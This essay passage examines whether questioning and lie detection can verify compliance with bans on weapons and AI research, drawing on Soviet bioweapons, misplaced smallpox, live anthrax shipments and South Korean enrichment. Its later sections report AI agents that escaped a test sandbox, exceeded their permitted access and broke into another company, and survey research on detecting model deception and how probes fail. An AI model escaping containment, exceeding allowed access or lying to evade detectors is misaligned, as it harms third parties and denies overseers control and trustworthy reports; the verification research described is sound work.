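The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer precedent, because it violated a ban from the start. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, shortly after its leaders decided to expand the programme and use genetic engineering in it. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in 1973. Its institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, studied bacteria, and the one at Koltsovo in Siberia studied viruses, according to slides from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. The Ministry of Defence had its own institutes in Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk.

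*The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), an article based on the first interview with one of Biopreparat's former directors, reports that the organization had 25,000 employees in the 1980s. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of more than 40,000 workers across at least 47 laboratories and test sites, only 1,000 to 2,000 of them experts on deadly pathogens. By either count, thousands of people could have given inspectors information.

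Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains why so few people in the Soviet programme knew the whole story. The programme was more secret than even the nuclear one, because the Biological Weapons Convention was about to make it illegal, and anyone who worked on it needed a special clearance. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. Former staff whom Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed could only make educated guesses about how the army would have used the weapons. However, military scientists did tell their Biopreparat colleagues things they were not supposed to know, sometimes when they were relaxing together.

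The KGB also told the scientists that the United States was secretly doing the same research, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Some of the scientists found these briefings crude, but those who believed them would have felt less guilty about lying to a foreign inspector.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director whom Urban interviewed, got the chance to head his own institute in Leningrad in 1975. He said nobody ever told him directly what the institute was for, and he worked out the programme's aims from top-secret documents. By the mid-1980s his staff were studying how to make plague more effective as a weapon, using harmless vaccine strains because the institute was in the middle of a city. He said he learned that the work broke a treaty only after he had defected to Britain. He had an obvious reason to play down what he knew, but if his account is true,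 he could have honestly denied knowing of any treaty violation, though he could not have said the same about working on weapons.

### The 1991 visits

In October 1989 a delegation from the US National Academy of Sciences met Soviet scientists at the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). According to people interviewed by Zilinskas and his colleague, the institute's former director, Yuri Ovchinnikov, had done more than any other scientist to persuade Soviet leaders to start the new weapons programme. The Americans' hosts may not have known about his role, but either way, a visitor who meets only the people a government has put forward can't learn much about what it is hiding.

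Pasechnik's defection changed more than such meetings could. The British weapons inspector David Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, dates the defection to late 1989, although Zilinskas gives March. Kelly writes that Britain and the United States already had an impressive amount of intelligence on the programme by the mid-1980s, but that senior policymakers paid attention only after Pasechnik provided his information. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times its estimated size.

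Margaret Thatcher and George Bush confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1990 invited a joint British and American team to visit Biopreparat sites. Long negotiations followed over the choice of sites, the length of the visits, the size of the team and even its vaccinations. Kelly says the negotiations gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

In January 1991 the team visited four institutes, in Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad. It had chosen them because Pasechnik knew them well and could provide recent details. At Obolensk, Soviet officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing airborne germs. Russia agreed to further visits in 1992, but refused to open its military biological sites. Years later a second defector told PBS that at least four military facilities had never received visitors.

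That defector was Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's chief scientist, who left for the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he writes that after seventeen years inside the organisation he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of its work. According to The Guardian (2001), he also confirmed what Pasechnik had said. Western officials had at first been cautious about Pasechnik's account because they knew little about him, so one witness with detailed inside knowledge had not been enough to settle the matter.

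Urban's visit to the Leningrad institute in December 1992 shows how unreliable official interviews could be even after the government had confessed. President Boris Yeltsin had admitted the programme that April, and Russia had named the institute in a declaration to the United Nations. Pasechnik's successor, Yevgeny Sventitsky, still told Urban that the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons. Another scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe Sventitsky.

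### What leaders knew

A country's leaders may not know about a secret programme, so questioning them may not remove the need to find the right laboratory. A government can keep its leaders ignorant, as Orlansky pointed out, and leaders can also choose to stay ignorant. Zilinskas cites former Soviet officials who said that under Leonid Brezhnev the Politburo, the country's highest decision-making body, left military matters to the defence ministry, and that Brezhnev disliked even thinking about nuclear weapons. This may have been indifference rather than a plan to be able to deny things later, but the reason would make little difference to an examiner.

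Gorbachev is a poor example of a leader who didn't know about a covert project. He denied to British and American leaders that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons programme. But the National Security Archive has published a translation of a memo about biological weapons that one of his officials sent him on 15 May 1990. Other documents from the period show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up, according to the History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). A reliable lie detector could have exposed any denial he made after reading the memo.

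Yeltsin, by contrast, may not have known that his ban was being broken. In August 1992, four months after he banned the programme, the British and American foreign ministers wrote to their Russian counterpart that parts of it seemed to be continuing "covertly and without his knowledge". If they were right, Yeltsin could have said that the work had stopped and passed even a perfect lie detector test, and Gerard's test for statesmen would then have cleared a government that was breaking the ban.

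Russia's own foreign ministry had the same difficulty as a foreign inspector. Grigory Berdennikov, the deputy foreign minister, admitted to Urban that the ministry did not really know what was happening inside Biopreparat. "When we speak to those people they say 'no'," he said. "So what can we do?"

### Finishing before the next round

A project can also be over before inspectors ask about it. The Manhattan Project took less than three years from its rapid expansion in late 1942 to the first bombs. If inspectors had questioned American physicists every five years, the whole effort could have fallen between two rounds of questioning. The physicists would still have remembered it at the next round, but the United States would already have had the bomb.

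An AI project could be much shorter. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban on training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Under their proposal, a group could keep at most 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities, and they calculate that it would take two years to reach the limit with that many. If training time falls in proportion to the number of chips, a hidden cluster of 160 would take about 73 days.

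If inspectors hold one round of questions a year, the chance that it falls within those 73 days is one in five. In the example with five people who know, the chance of exposing the training run while it is going on would therefore drop from 34 per cent to about 7 per cent. Preparing for the run would take longer and give inspectors more time. They could hold a round every two months, but questioning 10 per cent of a profession of 50,000 each time would require 30,000 interviews a year.

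### Three kinds of violator

Scher considers three kinds of potential violator: states with secret data centres; companies the authorities already know about, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which are highly capable but generally obey the law; and rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, who may act out of ideology. He expects this last group to make progress slowly, with contributions from many people, or through a new approach to AI, if they make any at all.

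Questioning is best suited to these companies. Inspectors know where they are and can get lists of their staff, and the government has no reason to protect a company that is breaking its laws. A company could still hide the purpose of an experiment from most of the people working on it, but it would have less control than a state over which employees inspectors meet.

Rogue researchers are harder to find but have no state to shield them. If one comes under suspicion, the police can usually question that person's colleagues, and Scher notes that some may reveal themselves by publishing results or organising events. A small group that stays quiet might never appear on an inspector's list. A secret state project presents all the difficulties at once, because inspectors may not know it exists and the government that would have to grant them access is running it.

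The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to enforce limits on research. It also requires countries to bring their AI chips into monitored facilities, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may not give enough assurance if a government deliberately undermines the search for chips in its own territory. Such a government could undermine interviews just as easily.

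The chance of reaching a secret project also depends on how broadly inspectors define the profession they sample. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers in the tens of thousands, but it could be thousands if only technical staff at the leading companies count, or tens of millions if all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies do. Questioning 5,000 people covers a tenth of a profession of 50,000, but only one person in 2,000 if the project could have recruited from 10 million. If five people know about the project and inspectors use the same test, the chance of exposure falls from 34 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

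### When AI does the research

Automation reduces the number of people worth questioning. Scher writes that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI systems are good enough at the research. A project that now has 50 researchers might then have five people directing it, or one. Its chance of exposure in the table would fall from 98.5 per cent to 34 or 8 per cent without any extra secrecy. AI systems are also trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if the systems are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

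As long as humans are in charge, at least one person would probably know about a covert project, because somebody has to decide what the AI systems work on. But that person could be an official with no background in AI, so inspectors who choose whom to question from a list of AI researchers would never pick them.

Other people would have to build the data centre, supply its power and replace broken chips. Like Owens, they could describe the equipment truthfully without knowing its purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments looking for hidden chips could interview technicians who specialise in building data centres. Interviewing these technicians would probably be more useful than questioning AI researchers, since the project may employ hardly any researchers.

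### Would somebody talk?

Large projects need many people, any of whom might talk without being questioned by an inspector. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling outsiders in any year. The chance that at least one of them talks within a year is then 63 per cent if 1,000 people know, but only 0.5 per cent if five do.

The Manhattan Project gives this objection some support. Shulman and Armstrong point out that the Soviet Union infiltrated it and that extensive espionage helped the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. But the spies had chosen to help Moscow or had entered the project on its behalf, so their success is little evidence of what routine interviews would have achieved. Ordinary workers had plenty of opportunity to talk. Wellerstein's figures imply about 360,000 departures by August 1945, but most of those who left did not know what their work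 was for.

Biopreparat's record is much less encouraging. It operated for about 16 years before Pasechnik became the first known defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme. If it had an average of 12,500 employees over that time, half its later size, the rate was one defection per 200,000 person-years. At the same rate, a project with 50 members would run for 4,000 years on average before anyone defected.

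That rate is too low to apply everywhere. It rests on a single event, and Western agencies may have had informants who were never made public. Soviet citizens could also rarely travel abroad, whereas people in a freer country would have more opportunities to talk and would risk less by doing so. Still, Biopreparat shows that an organisation can employ thousands of scientists on illegal work for well over a decade before one of them defects. Pasechnik said that many of his colleagues were cynical about the work and saw no reason to give up a well-paid job.

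An earlier case suggests that questioning can reveal secret work when a government no longer controls the people being questioned. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, its army quickly took several hundred thousand prisoners, some of whom had worked at military facilities in peacetime. German intelligence officers questioned those likely to know about secret work. According to Zilinskas, the results pointed to three institutes in the Moscow region and four in the Leningrad region that supposedly worked on biological weapons. Some of the information was wrong, but he considers much of it worthwhile. No inspectorate could or should question people under such conditions. But as with Pasechnik and Alibek, the prisoners' own government could no longer choose who spoke or listen to what they said.

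Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert AI projects. Both depend partly on insiders who decide to talk. Automation would make them less effective too, because if only five people know about a project, only those five could reveal its purpose.

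## Why can an honest answer still be wrong?

The people running a secret project can deliberately keep its workers ignorant, but people also get things wrong about their own work when nobody has deceived them. A laboratory director may sincerely think that her lab complies with a ban, say so, and pass any lie-detection test, because the test only checks whether she believes what she says. Inspectors need to know whether her statement matches what is in the lab's freezers, which she may never have checked.

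A dishonest answer can also be correct. An official may lie that a secret weapons programme has ended, believing it is still running, when his government in fact closed it the year before. A good test would flag him even though his statement is true.

A sincere denial is stronger evidence of compliance when the speaker would be more likely to know about a violation. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a laboratory is breaking the ban, and have a lie detector that never makes mistakes. If the director would have a 90 per cent chance of knowing about any violation, her sincere denial lowers the probability of a violation from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If she would have a 10 per cent chance of knowing, it lowers the probability only to about 9 per cent.

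People can make honest mistakes about a ban. They may not know what their laboratory holds or what it did before they arrived. They may misread the rule, misremember the work or misjudge what their research will lead to. They may also believe, after taking reasonable precautions, that a dangerous system is safe.

### Smallpox in a cold room

After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, it recommended keeping the virus in only two places, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a Russian state laboratory. On 1 July 2014, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was preparing to move out of a building on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Maryland. He looked inside 12 cardboard boxes, not his own, in the back corner of a cold room. According to the FDA (2016), they held 327 sealed glass vials, six of them labeled as smallpox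 virus or its milder form, alastrim.

The labels suggested that the vials dated from between about 1946 and 1964, before the building existed. The FDA never found out who made them or how they got there. The scientist had used the room since 1992 and recalled that it was not empty when he arrived. For 22 years he could have told an inspector that he knew of no smallpox in the building and passed a perfect lie detector test. His colleagues could probably have done the same, because several laboratories shared the room and nobody was responsible for everything in it.

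The CDC's director, Tom Frieden, blamed poor inventory control, according to Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH*. The FDA did not fully inventory its laboratories in 1980, or in 2003, when a federal programme for controlling dangerous pathogens began. An inspector would therefore have learned more by asking whether anyone had ever checked every box, and the honest answer would have been no.

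The staff also broke a rule while trying to handle the vials properly. An FDA manager carried the boxes by hand to another building on the instructions of the NIH official responsible for dangerous pathogens. The FDA later concluded that this did not follow the CDC's guidelines for packaging and moving such material.

### Anthrax with a death certificate

Staff at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, killed anthrax spores with gamma radiation so that other laboratories could use the dead spores to develop defences. Between 2004 and 2015 they prepared 86 lots, tested each one for live spores, found none and issued a "death certificate" for it, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). On 22 May 2015 a private company reported that it had found live spores in a shipment. Dugway still had 33 of the lots, and when its staff retested them with a new method,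 17 contained live spores. *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the total at 575 shipments of live spores to 194 laboratories and contractors.

A scientist who had signed one of the certificates could have sincerely told an inspector that the spores were dead, and shown a test result to support it. Defense One's *You’re Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015) reported that a Pentagon review committee concluded in July 2015 that staff appeared to have followed their protocols correctly. But the protocols were inadequate. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reported that Dugway tested only 5 per cent of each sample, the smallest share at any of the four Pentagon laboratories that handled anthrax.

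If a sample contained ten live spores scattered at random, a test that used 5 per cent of it would miss all ten about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), even if it detected every spore in that portion. The committee also suspected that radiation had damaged some spores without killing them, so that they began to grow too late for the test to detect. To be certain that a batch was dead, the staff would have had to use up all of it in testing.

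The U.S. Army investigators reported five months after the Pentagon committee and were harsher. They found that staff had not always followed the rules, and that some had manipulated or carelessly produced documents certifying that the spores were dead. They could not establish that these failings had caused the live shipments. A lie-detection test might have exposed someone who falsified a record, but a careful, honest colleague could also have shipped live anthrax without knowing it.

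The regulators did not know how often such failures happened either. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reports that the federal programme overseeing dangerous pathogens counted 10 cases of incomplete inactivation from 2003 to 2015, and that auditors found 11 more. A regulator who sincerely gave the official figure would have reported fewer than half of the known cases.

### South Korea's uranium

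On 23 August 2004 the South Korean government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced about 200 milligrams, with an average enrichment of about 10 per cent. The scientists knew about the experiments, but the government said it had discovered them only in June 2004, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

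The IAEA asked to visit the institute's laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but did not allow them to take samples, and it continued to state that the laser programme used no nuclear material, which was false. If the government's account is true, the officials responsible for that statement could have believed it. But the institute's president had authorised the experiments and some 14 scientists had taken part, so about 15 people could not have made the statement sincerely.

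Even one of those 15 might have sincerely denied breaking a rule if he thought a few milligrams made in a laboratory did not need reporting. But the country's agreement with the IAEA required it to report both the uranium used in the experiments and the product. An inspector would have had a better chance of exposing the experiments by asking about uranium than by asking about violations.

The government's claim of ignorance was convenient, and the refused visits fit a cover-up at least as well as ignorance. Inspectors could establish from samples what the scientists had made, but not whether a minister knew about it. Lie detection might have helped with that narrower question, since they would have been testing a few officials about a known event. The result would have affected how much blame the government deserved, but South Korea had failed to report the uranium either way.

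South Korea also admitted in March 2004 that scientists had carried out an experiment to separate plutonium in 1982. Samples from a reactor site in Seoul had contained traces of plutonium in November 1997, but the country did not acknowledge the experiment when the IAEA first asked about it in 1999. By 2004, officials said, no operating records or technical reports remained. A scientist trying to recall dates and quantities after 22 years could easily make sincere mistakes. The IAEA could tell from the samples, without relying on anyone's memory, that the experiment took place no later than 1982.

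The surviving records were also unreliable. An inventory dated 31 May 1982 listed the experiment's nuclear fuel as still in the reactor, although South Korea later said scientists had dissolved it in April and May. An inspector who checked a witness's memory against that inventory might have rejected a correct answer.

### What OpenAI knew in July 2026

With AI, a developer can also be wrong about what its own systems are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its AI models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. They were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. No human had directed them to do this, according to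 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The company's blog post and technical report make it possible to trace who noticed what:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who at OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | Used their message board to move through the internal network | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
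| 5 July | Had taken control of an internal software store, which then failed | Security staff, whose leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 19 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure | Security staff, after an alert |
| 20 July | (Test already being shut down) | Investigators, who linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack |

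Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. If an inspector had asked OpenAI's executives that day whether their agents were responsible, they could apparently have denied it and passed a perfect lie-detection test.

OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack partly by accident. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI confirms in its technical report that Hugging Face had replaced two of them while responding to the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

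A sincere answer to a broader question would have depended on whom the inspector asked. If she had asked in June whether any agent had ever reached the internet without permission, the team that saw this happen in late May could not sincerely have said no, but a senior manager who had not heard from that team could have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the events of May and June as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Inspectors who question only senior people, who seem to have the most authority, may get the least informed answers.

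Most of this history comes from OpenAI, though it hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the May sighting and the June alert, which matter most for deciding whether a denial would have been sincere.

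Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's cases involved three organisations and came from tests dating back to April. Anthropic's staff could have sincerely denied the breaches until they first noticed them.

### Rules that depend on forecasts

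A laboratory can test for uranium or smallpox virus, but a ban on AI research may depend on what the research will make possible. Scher leaves open exactly which research governments should prohibit, but the draft agreement he works from mainly targets research likely to advance the most capable AI systems. To comply, a researcher has to predict the consequences of her own work. An engineer who makes a medical-imaging program more efficient might sincerely believe the work is irrelevant to frontier AI, and be wrong because the same technique works for language models.

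A researcher's own experiments might not show how important her discovery is. Scher cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important algorithmic advances differs between small and large training runs. A method that barely helps in a small run could therefore matter a great deal in a large one. She could report the small result accurately and still give inspectors the wrong idea of what she had discovered.

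Developers can't be sure about a finished system either. They can't reliably predict how a change in training will affect a model's abilities, or establish the upper limit of those abilities. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so good behaviour in a test may not continue outside it. A developer who says that a model cannot do something dangerous may only mean that nobody has seen it do so.

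A safety measure can mislead people in the same way. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's staff blocked the weaknesses they had found in the software store, and on 7 July they restarted the cybersecurity tests. The next day, the agents got back on the internet by a new route. An employee who said on 7 July that the problem was under control would have been wrong, even if she was sincere and had evidence for it.

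### Making honest answers more accurate

The simplest remedy is to ask people how they know. A scientist at Dugway could truthfully have said that she tested 5 per cent of each sample, and that answer might have worried a statistician more than any sign of nervousness. OpenAI's managers could have explained why they thought the sandbox was secure, and an inspector could then have asked to speak to whoever monitored it. Such questions separate what people have checked from what they assume, though they won't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of.

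More precise rules would also help, such as the limit of 10²⁴ training operations in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A technician can count operations without having to predict what the system will be able to do. Scher also suggests limiting computer code to 5 per cent of the training data. However, such limits measure danger only indirectly. If algorithms improve, a model below the limit may become as capable as earlier models above it, which is why the draft agreement also restricts research.

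A precise rule can still be impossible to check. American law required laboratories with even one live anthrax spore to register with the CDC but exempted those with only dead spores. No practical test could confirm that a laboratory had no live spores. U.S. Army investigators recommended that regulators consider exempting amounts too small to infect anyone. Laboratories could then have a little live anthrax without registering, but they would have a better chance of knowing whether they were following the rule.

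For research whose consequences are hard to judge, Scher proposes pre-registration. Organisations and researchers whose work comes close to what is prohibited would submit their plans to the verification authorities before starting. Reviewers, perhaps with automated help, would pick out the projects likely to break the rules. Universities already review experiments on people beforehand, and the FDA reviews clinical trials. Scher expects automation could make the process much faster for AI.

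Scher thinks pre-registration would mainly prevent accidental violations. A researcher who is unsure about the rule no longer has to interpret it alone. But the reviewers also have to predict where research will lead, which Scher acknowledges is inherently difficult, so they would make some honest mistakes in the researcher's place. That is still an improvement if reviewers see many projects and learn from their errors, which a single laboratory has less opportunity to do.

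Pre-registration would have made little difference in the case of the smallpox vials, since nobody was planning to do anything with them. In South Korea it might have helped, because the institute's president would have had to describe the uranium experiments in advance or deliberately leave them out. OpenAI's plan would presumably have described what the company intended, which was to run tests in a sandbox without internet access, and a reviewer could have approved it in good faith.

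Good records help most with old work and forgotten materials. Since the discovery of the vials, the FDA has required departing scientists to hand over or destroy their dangerous samples. Every storage unit for such samples must have a named person in charge and an up-to-date electronic inventory. The agency also planned unannounced audits. But the virologist Peter Jahrling told Reardon (*Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH*, 2014) that somebody could count every ampoule and still miss a forgotten stock, because disorganised scientists might have put samples in unexpected places decades ago.

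A duty to declare more can also prompt a government to examine its own laboratories. South Korea disclosed the laser experiments in its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access. The government said it had discovered them two months earlier. The IAEA's Board of Governors said the case demonstrated the protocol's usefulness (IAEA, 2004).

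But records can repeat the mistakes of the people who write them, as the death certificates at Dugway did. Someone, preferably not the maker, therefore has to examine the material or system itself. Without having to judge whether anyone was telling the truth, a private company found the live anthrax, the IAEA detected the plutonium through sampling, and Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

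Independent checks can fail if they are too narrow or too slow. Inspectors visited the Army's laboratories every two or three years, but they examined written procedures and cleanliness, not how staff produced the spores. The IAEA treated its 1997 plutonium result cautiously because the sampling technique was fairly new, and confirmation came only in October 2003. For AI, Scher recommends that outsiders test models for unexplained gains in ability. He thinks such a gain could justify an investigation but not prove a violation, because nobody can predict those abilities well.

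### Do deliberate violations matter more?

Honest mistakes are arguably a minor problem, because the most dangerous violators break the rules on purpose, and some of these cases support that view. The IAEA's board called South Korea's failure to report its experiments a serious concern, but noted that the amounts of nuclear material were not significant and that there was no sign that the work had continued. The Army investigators concluded that the anthrax shipments had posed no risk to public health.

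The objection is largely right for nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody makes that much by accident. It is weaker for pathogens, because a virus can spread from one forgotten vial whatever its owner intended. It is also weaker for AI, since OpenAI's agents attacked another company even though nobody at OpenAI wanted them to.

Honest mistakes also give deliberate violators an excuse. Suppose inspectors uncover 100 violations in a year, 90 accidental and 10 deliberate. Everyone responsible says it was an accident, and nine times out of ten that is true. If pre-registration and better records prevented 80 of the accidents, half of the remaining 20 violations would be deliberate, and the excuse would be much less believable. Scher similarly argues that, with pre-registration, a violation would mean either that the authorities had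 misclassified a project or that somebody had evaded the process, which would itself be a flagrant breach.

Fewer accidents would make lie detection more useful. Suppose inspectors test everyone who claims that a violation was accidental, and the test flags 80 per cent of liars and 16 per cent of honest people. If 10 of 100 violations are deliberate, about 36 per cent of the people flagged are lying. If fewer accidents reduce the total to 20 violations, 10 of them still deliberate, the figure rises to 83 per cent with the same test.

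## Can AI systems be questioned about the work they did?

If AI systems take over much of the research, as Scher expects, the people in charge may know little about individual experiments. OpenAI's executives apparently did not know in July 2026 that their agents had attacked Hugging Face. Inspectors might learn more by questioning the system that did the work.

Most such systems are language models, programs that produce text a word or part of a word at a time. Researchers usually count a model's false statement as a lie only if the model "believes" the opposite, which excludes honest mistakes. They infer its beliefs from the answers it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie.

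### What questioning a model involves

The simplest method is for an inspector to ask the model in words. She could ask whether it had tested any new training methods, then whether its last answer was a lie. She can also see how close the model came to answering differently, because it assigns a probability to each possible next word. In one technique, she asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspect statement, and a program looks for the pattern of probabilities that tends to follow a lie.

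Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. An inspector can compare this reasoning with the answer and see, for example, that a model wrote that it should deny something and then denied it. If there is too much text for people to read, a second AI model can read it.

The most technical method uses a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. Researchers record the activations for statements the model represents as true and for statements it represents as false. They then choose a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for falsehoods and low for truths:

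score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Finally, researchers set a threshold, often one that flags 1 per cent of ordinary answers. A brain scanner gives a blurred, indirect picture of nerve cells, but a probe reads the model's internal numbers exactly, so any errors come from the inference drawn from them. However, the inspector needs access to the model's internals, which the owner may regard as its most valuable secret.

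### The labelling problem

To measure how often a detector is right, researchers need examples they know to be lies and examples they know to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has such examples for the lies that matter most. They call these strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome.

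Some apparent deception is only a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without intending to, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably acting on a similar learned reflex, not trying to influence what Alice believes. By contrast, a poker player who bluffs would behave differently if she thought her opponent had seen her cards. To show that a model is deceiving strategically, researchers would have to vary its circumstances in a similar way and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

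Role-play can also be mistaken for lying. In one widely used test, the model's instructions cast it as a Secret Service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and the president asks whether they are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but added descriptions of its own rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. The test would score this as dishonest, although a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying. When asked who would write such instructions, Gemini very often guessed an AI researcher.

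Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop that identity. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first instruction changed Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen was sincere.

A model that falsely tells an inspector it did no prohibited research might be carrying out a plan to deceive her, but it might also be repeating an answer it learned in training, playing a role or relying on false information in its instructions. A lie detector that works in one of these cases could fail in the others.

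Smith and colleagues think the existing ways around this problem help but are not enough. If researchers label lies by reading a model's written reasoning, they will count as honest any lie that the reasoning doesn't mention. If they train a belief into a model, they still have to check that it holds the belief. We can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions by guessing that it wants food or safety, but we are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. In a pure conversation, the model also takes no actions that we could compare with its words. This lack of actions should be less of a problem with a model that does research, because it runs programs and changes files.

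A probe trained on simple lies might still catch strategic ones, but nobody can yet test whether it does. The polygraph has a similar weakness in arms control, where inspectors have few known violators to test it on. In February 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI held a workshop for about 25 AI researchers. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), they agreed almost unanimously that studies of deception detection must explain how they established whether a model was really lying.

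### Models trained to lie

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to meet that demand. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and in most of them found little evidence of a belief that contradicted what the model said. They therefore trained 13 models of their own, each of which mentions a hidden behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it when asked.

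One of these models, for example, treats the user as a woman. It chooses feminine word endings when translating a sentence into French, but when the user asks, it says it has no information about her gender. On unfamiliar tasks, the better version of the gender models acted on the hidden belief 78 per cent of the time, which suggests that it had learned to do more than give a stock denial.

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues instructed 31 ordinary models to lie about trivia questions that they could answer correctly. All the detectors tended to work better on more capable models, but three of the four did much worse on the models trained to lie. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The accuracy index is the one used earlier for the polygraph.

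| Detector | Balanced accuracy: instructed lies | Balanced accuracy: trained-in lies | Accuracy index: instructed lies | Accuracy index: trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the answer did little better than guessing in practice, although its index of 0.75 shows that the activations still held some information. Its threshold had been set on ordinary answers and was wrong for these models. An inspector would have trouble correcting it because she would have no known lies from the model she was inspecting.

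The fourth detector, an AI judge that read the model's written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This score is partly an artefact, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief. They also did not train any model to evade the detectors.

They find it plausible that lie detection can help as one tool among several, but they consider stronger claims, such as 95 per cent confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, well out of reach. They caution that a model might come to lie in ways their training doesn't imitate. For inspectors, though, one of the most worrying cases is a model whose owner has deliberately trained it to deny something.

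### Later results

Some later work supports the pessimistic reading. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector index of 0.90 to 1.00 when the model was instructed to deceive, but only 0.53 to 0.72 when it deceived without instructions.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, offer one explanation for such failures. They gave models simple sums with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets, then compared a wrong answer in square brackets with a correct one in round brackets. Nearly all the earlier probes they tested rated the wrong answer as more truthful. The probes had apparently learned to recognise obedience, which often goes together with truth in their training examples. A model whose owner has ordered it to deny a project is obeying when it lies, so a probe of this kind could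 pass exactly the denials that inspectors need to catch.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples in which the correct answer broke the instructions. It passed all their tests, which is less impressive than it sounds because they had designed the probe with those tests in mind. It also did well, with an index of about 0.98, on models playing characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians.

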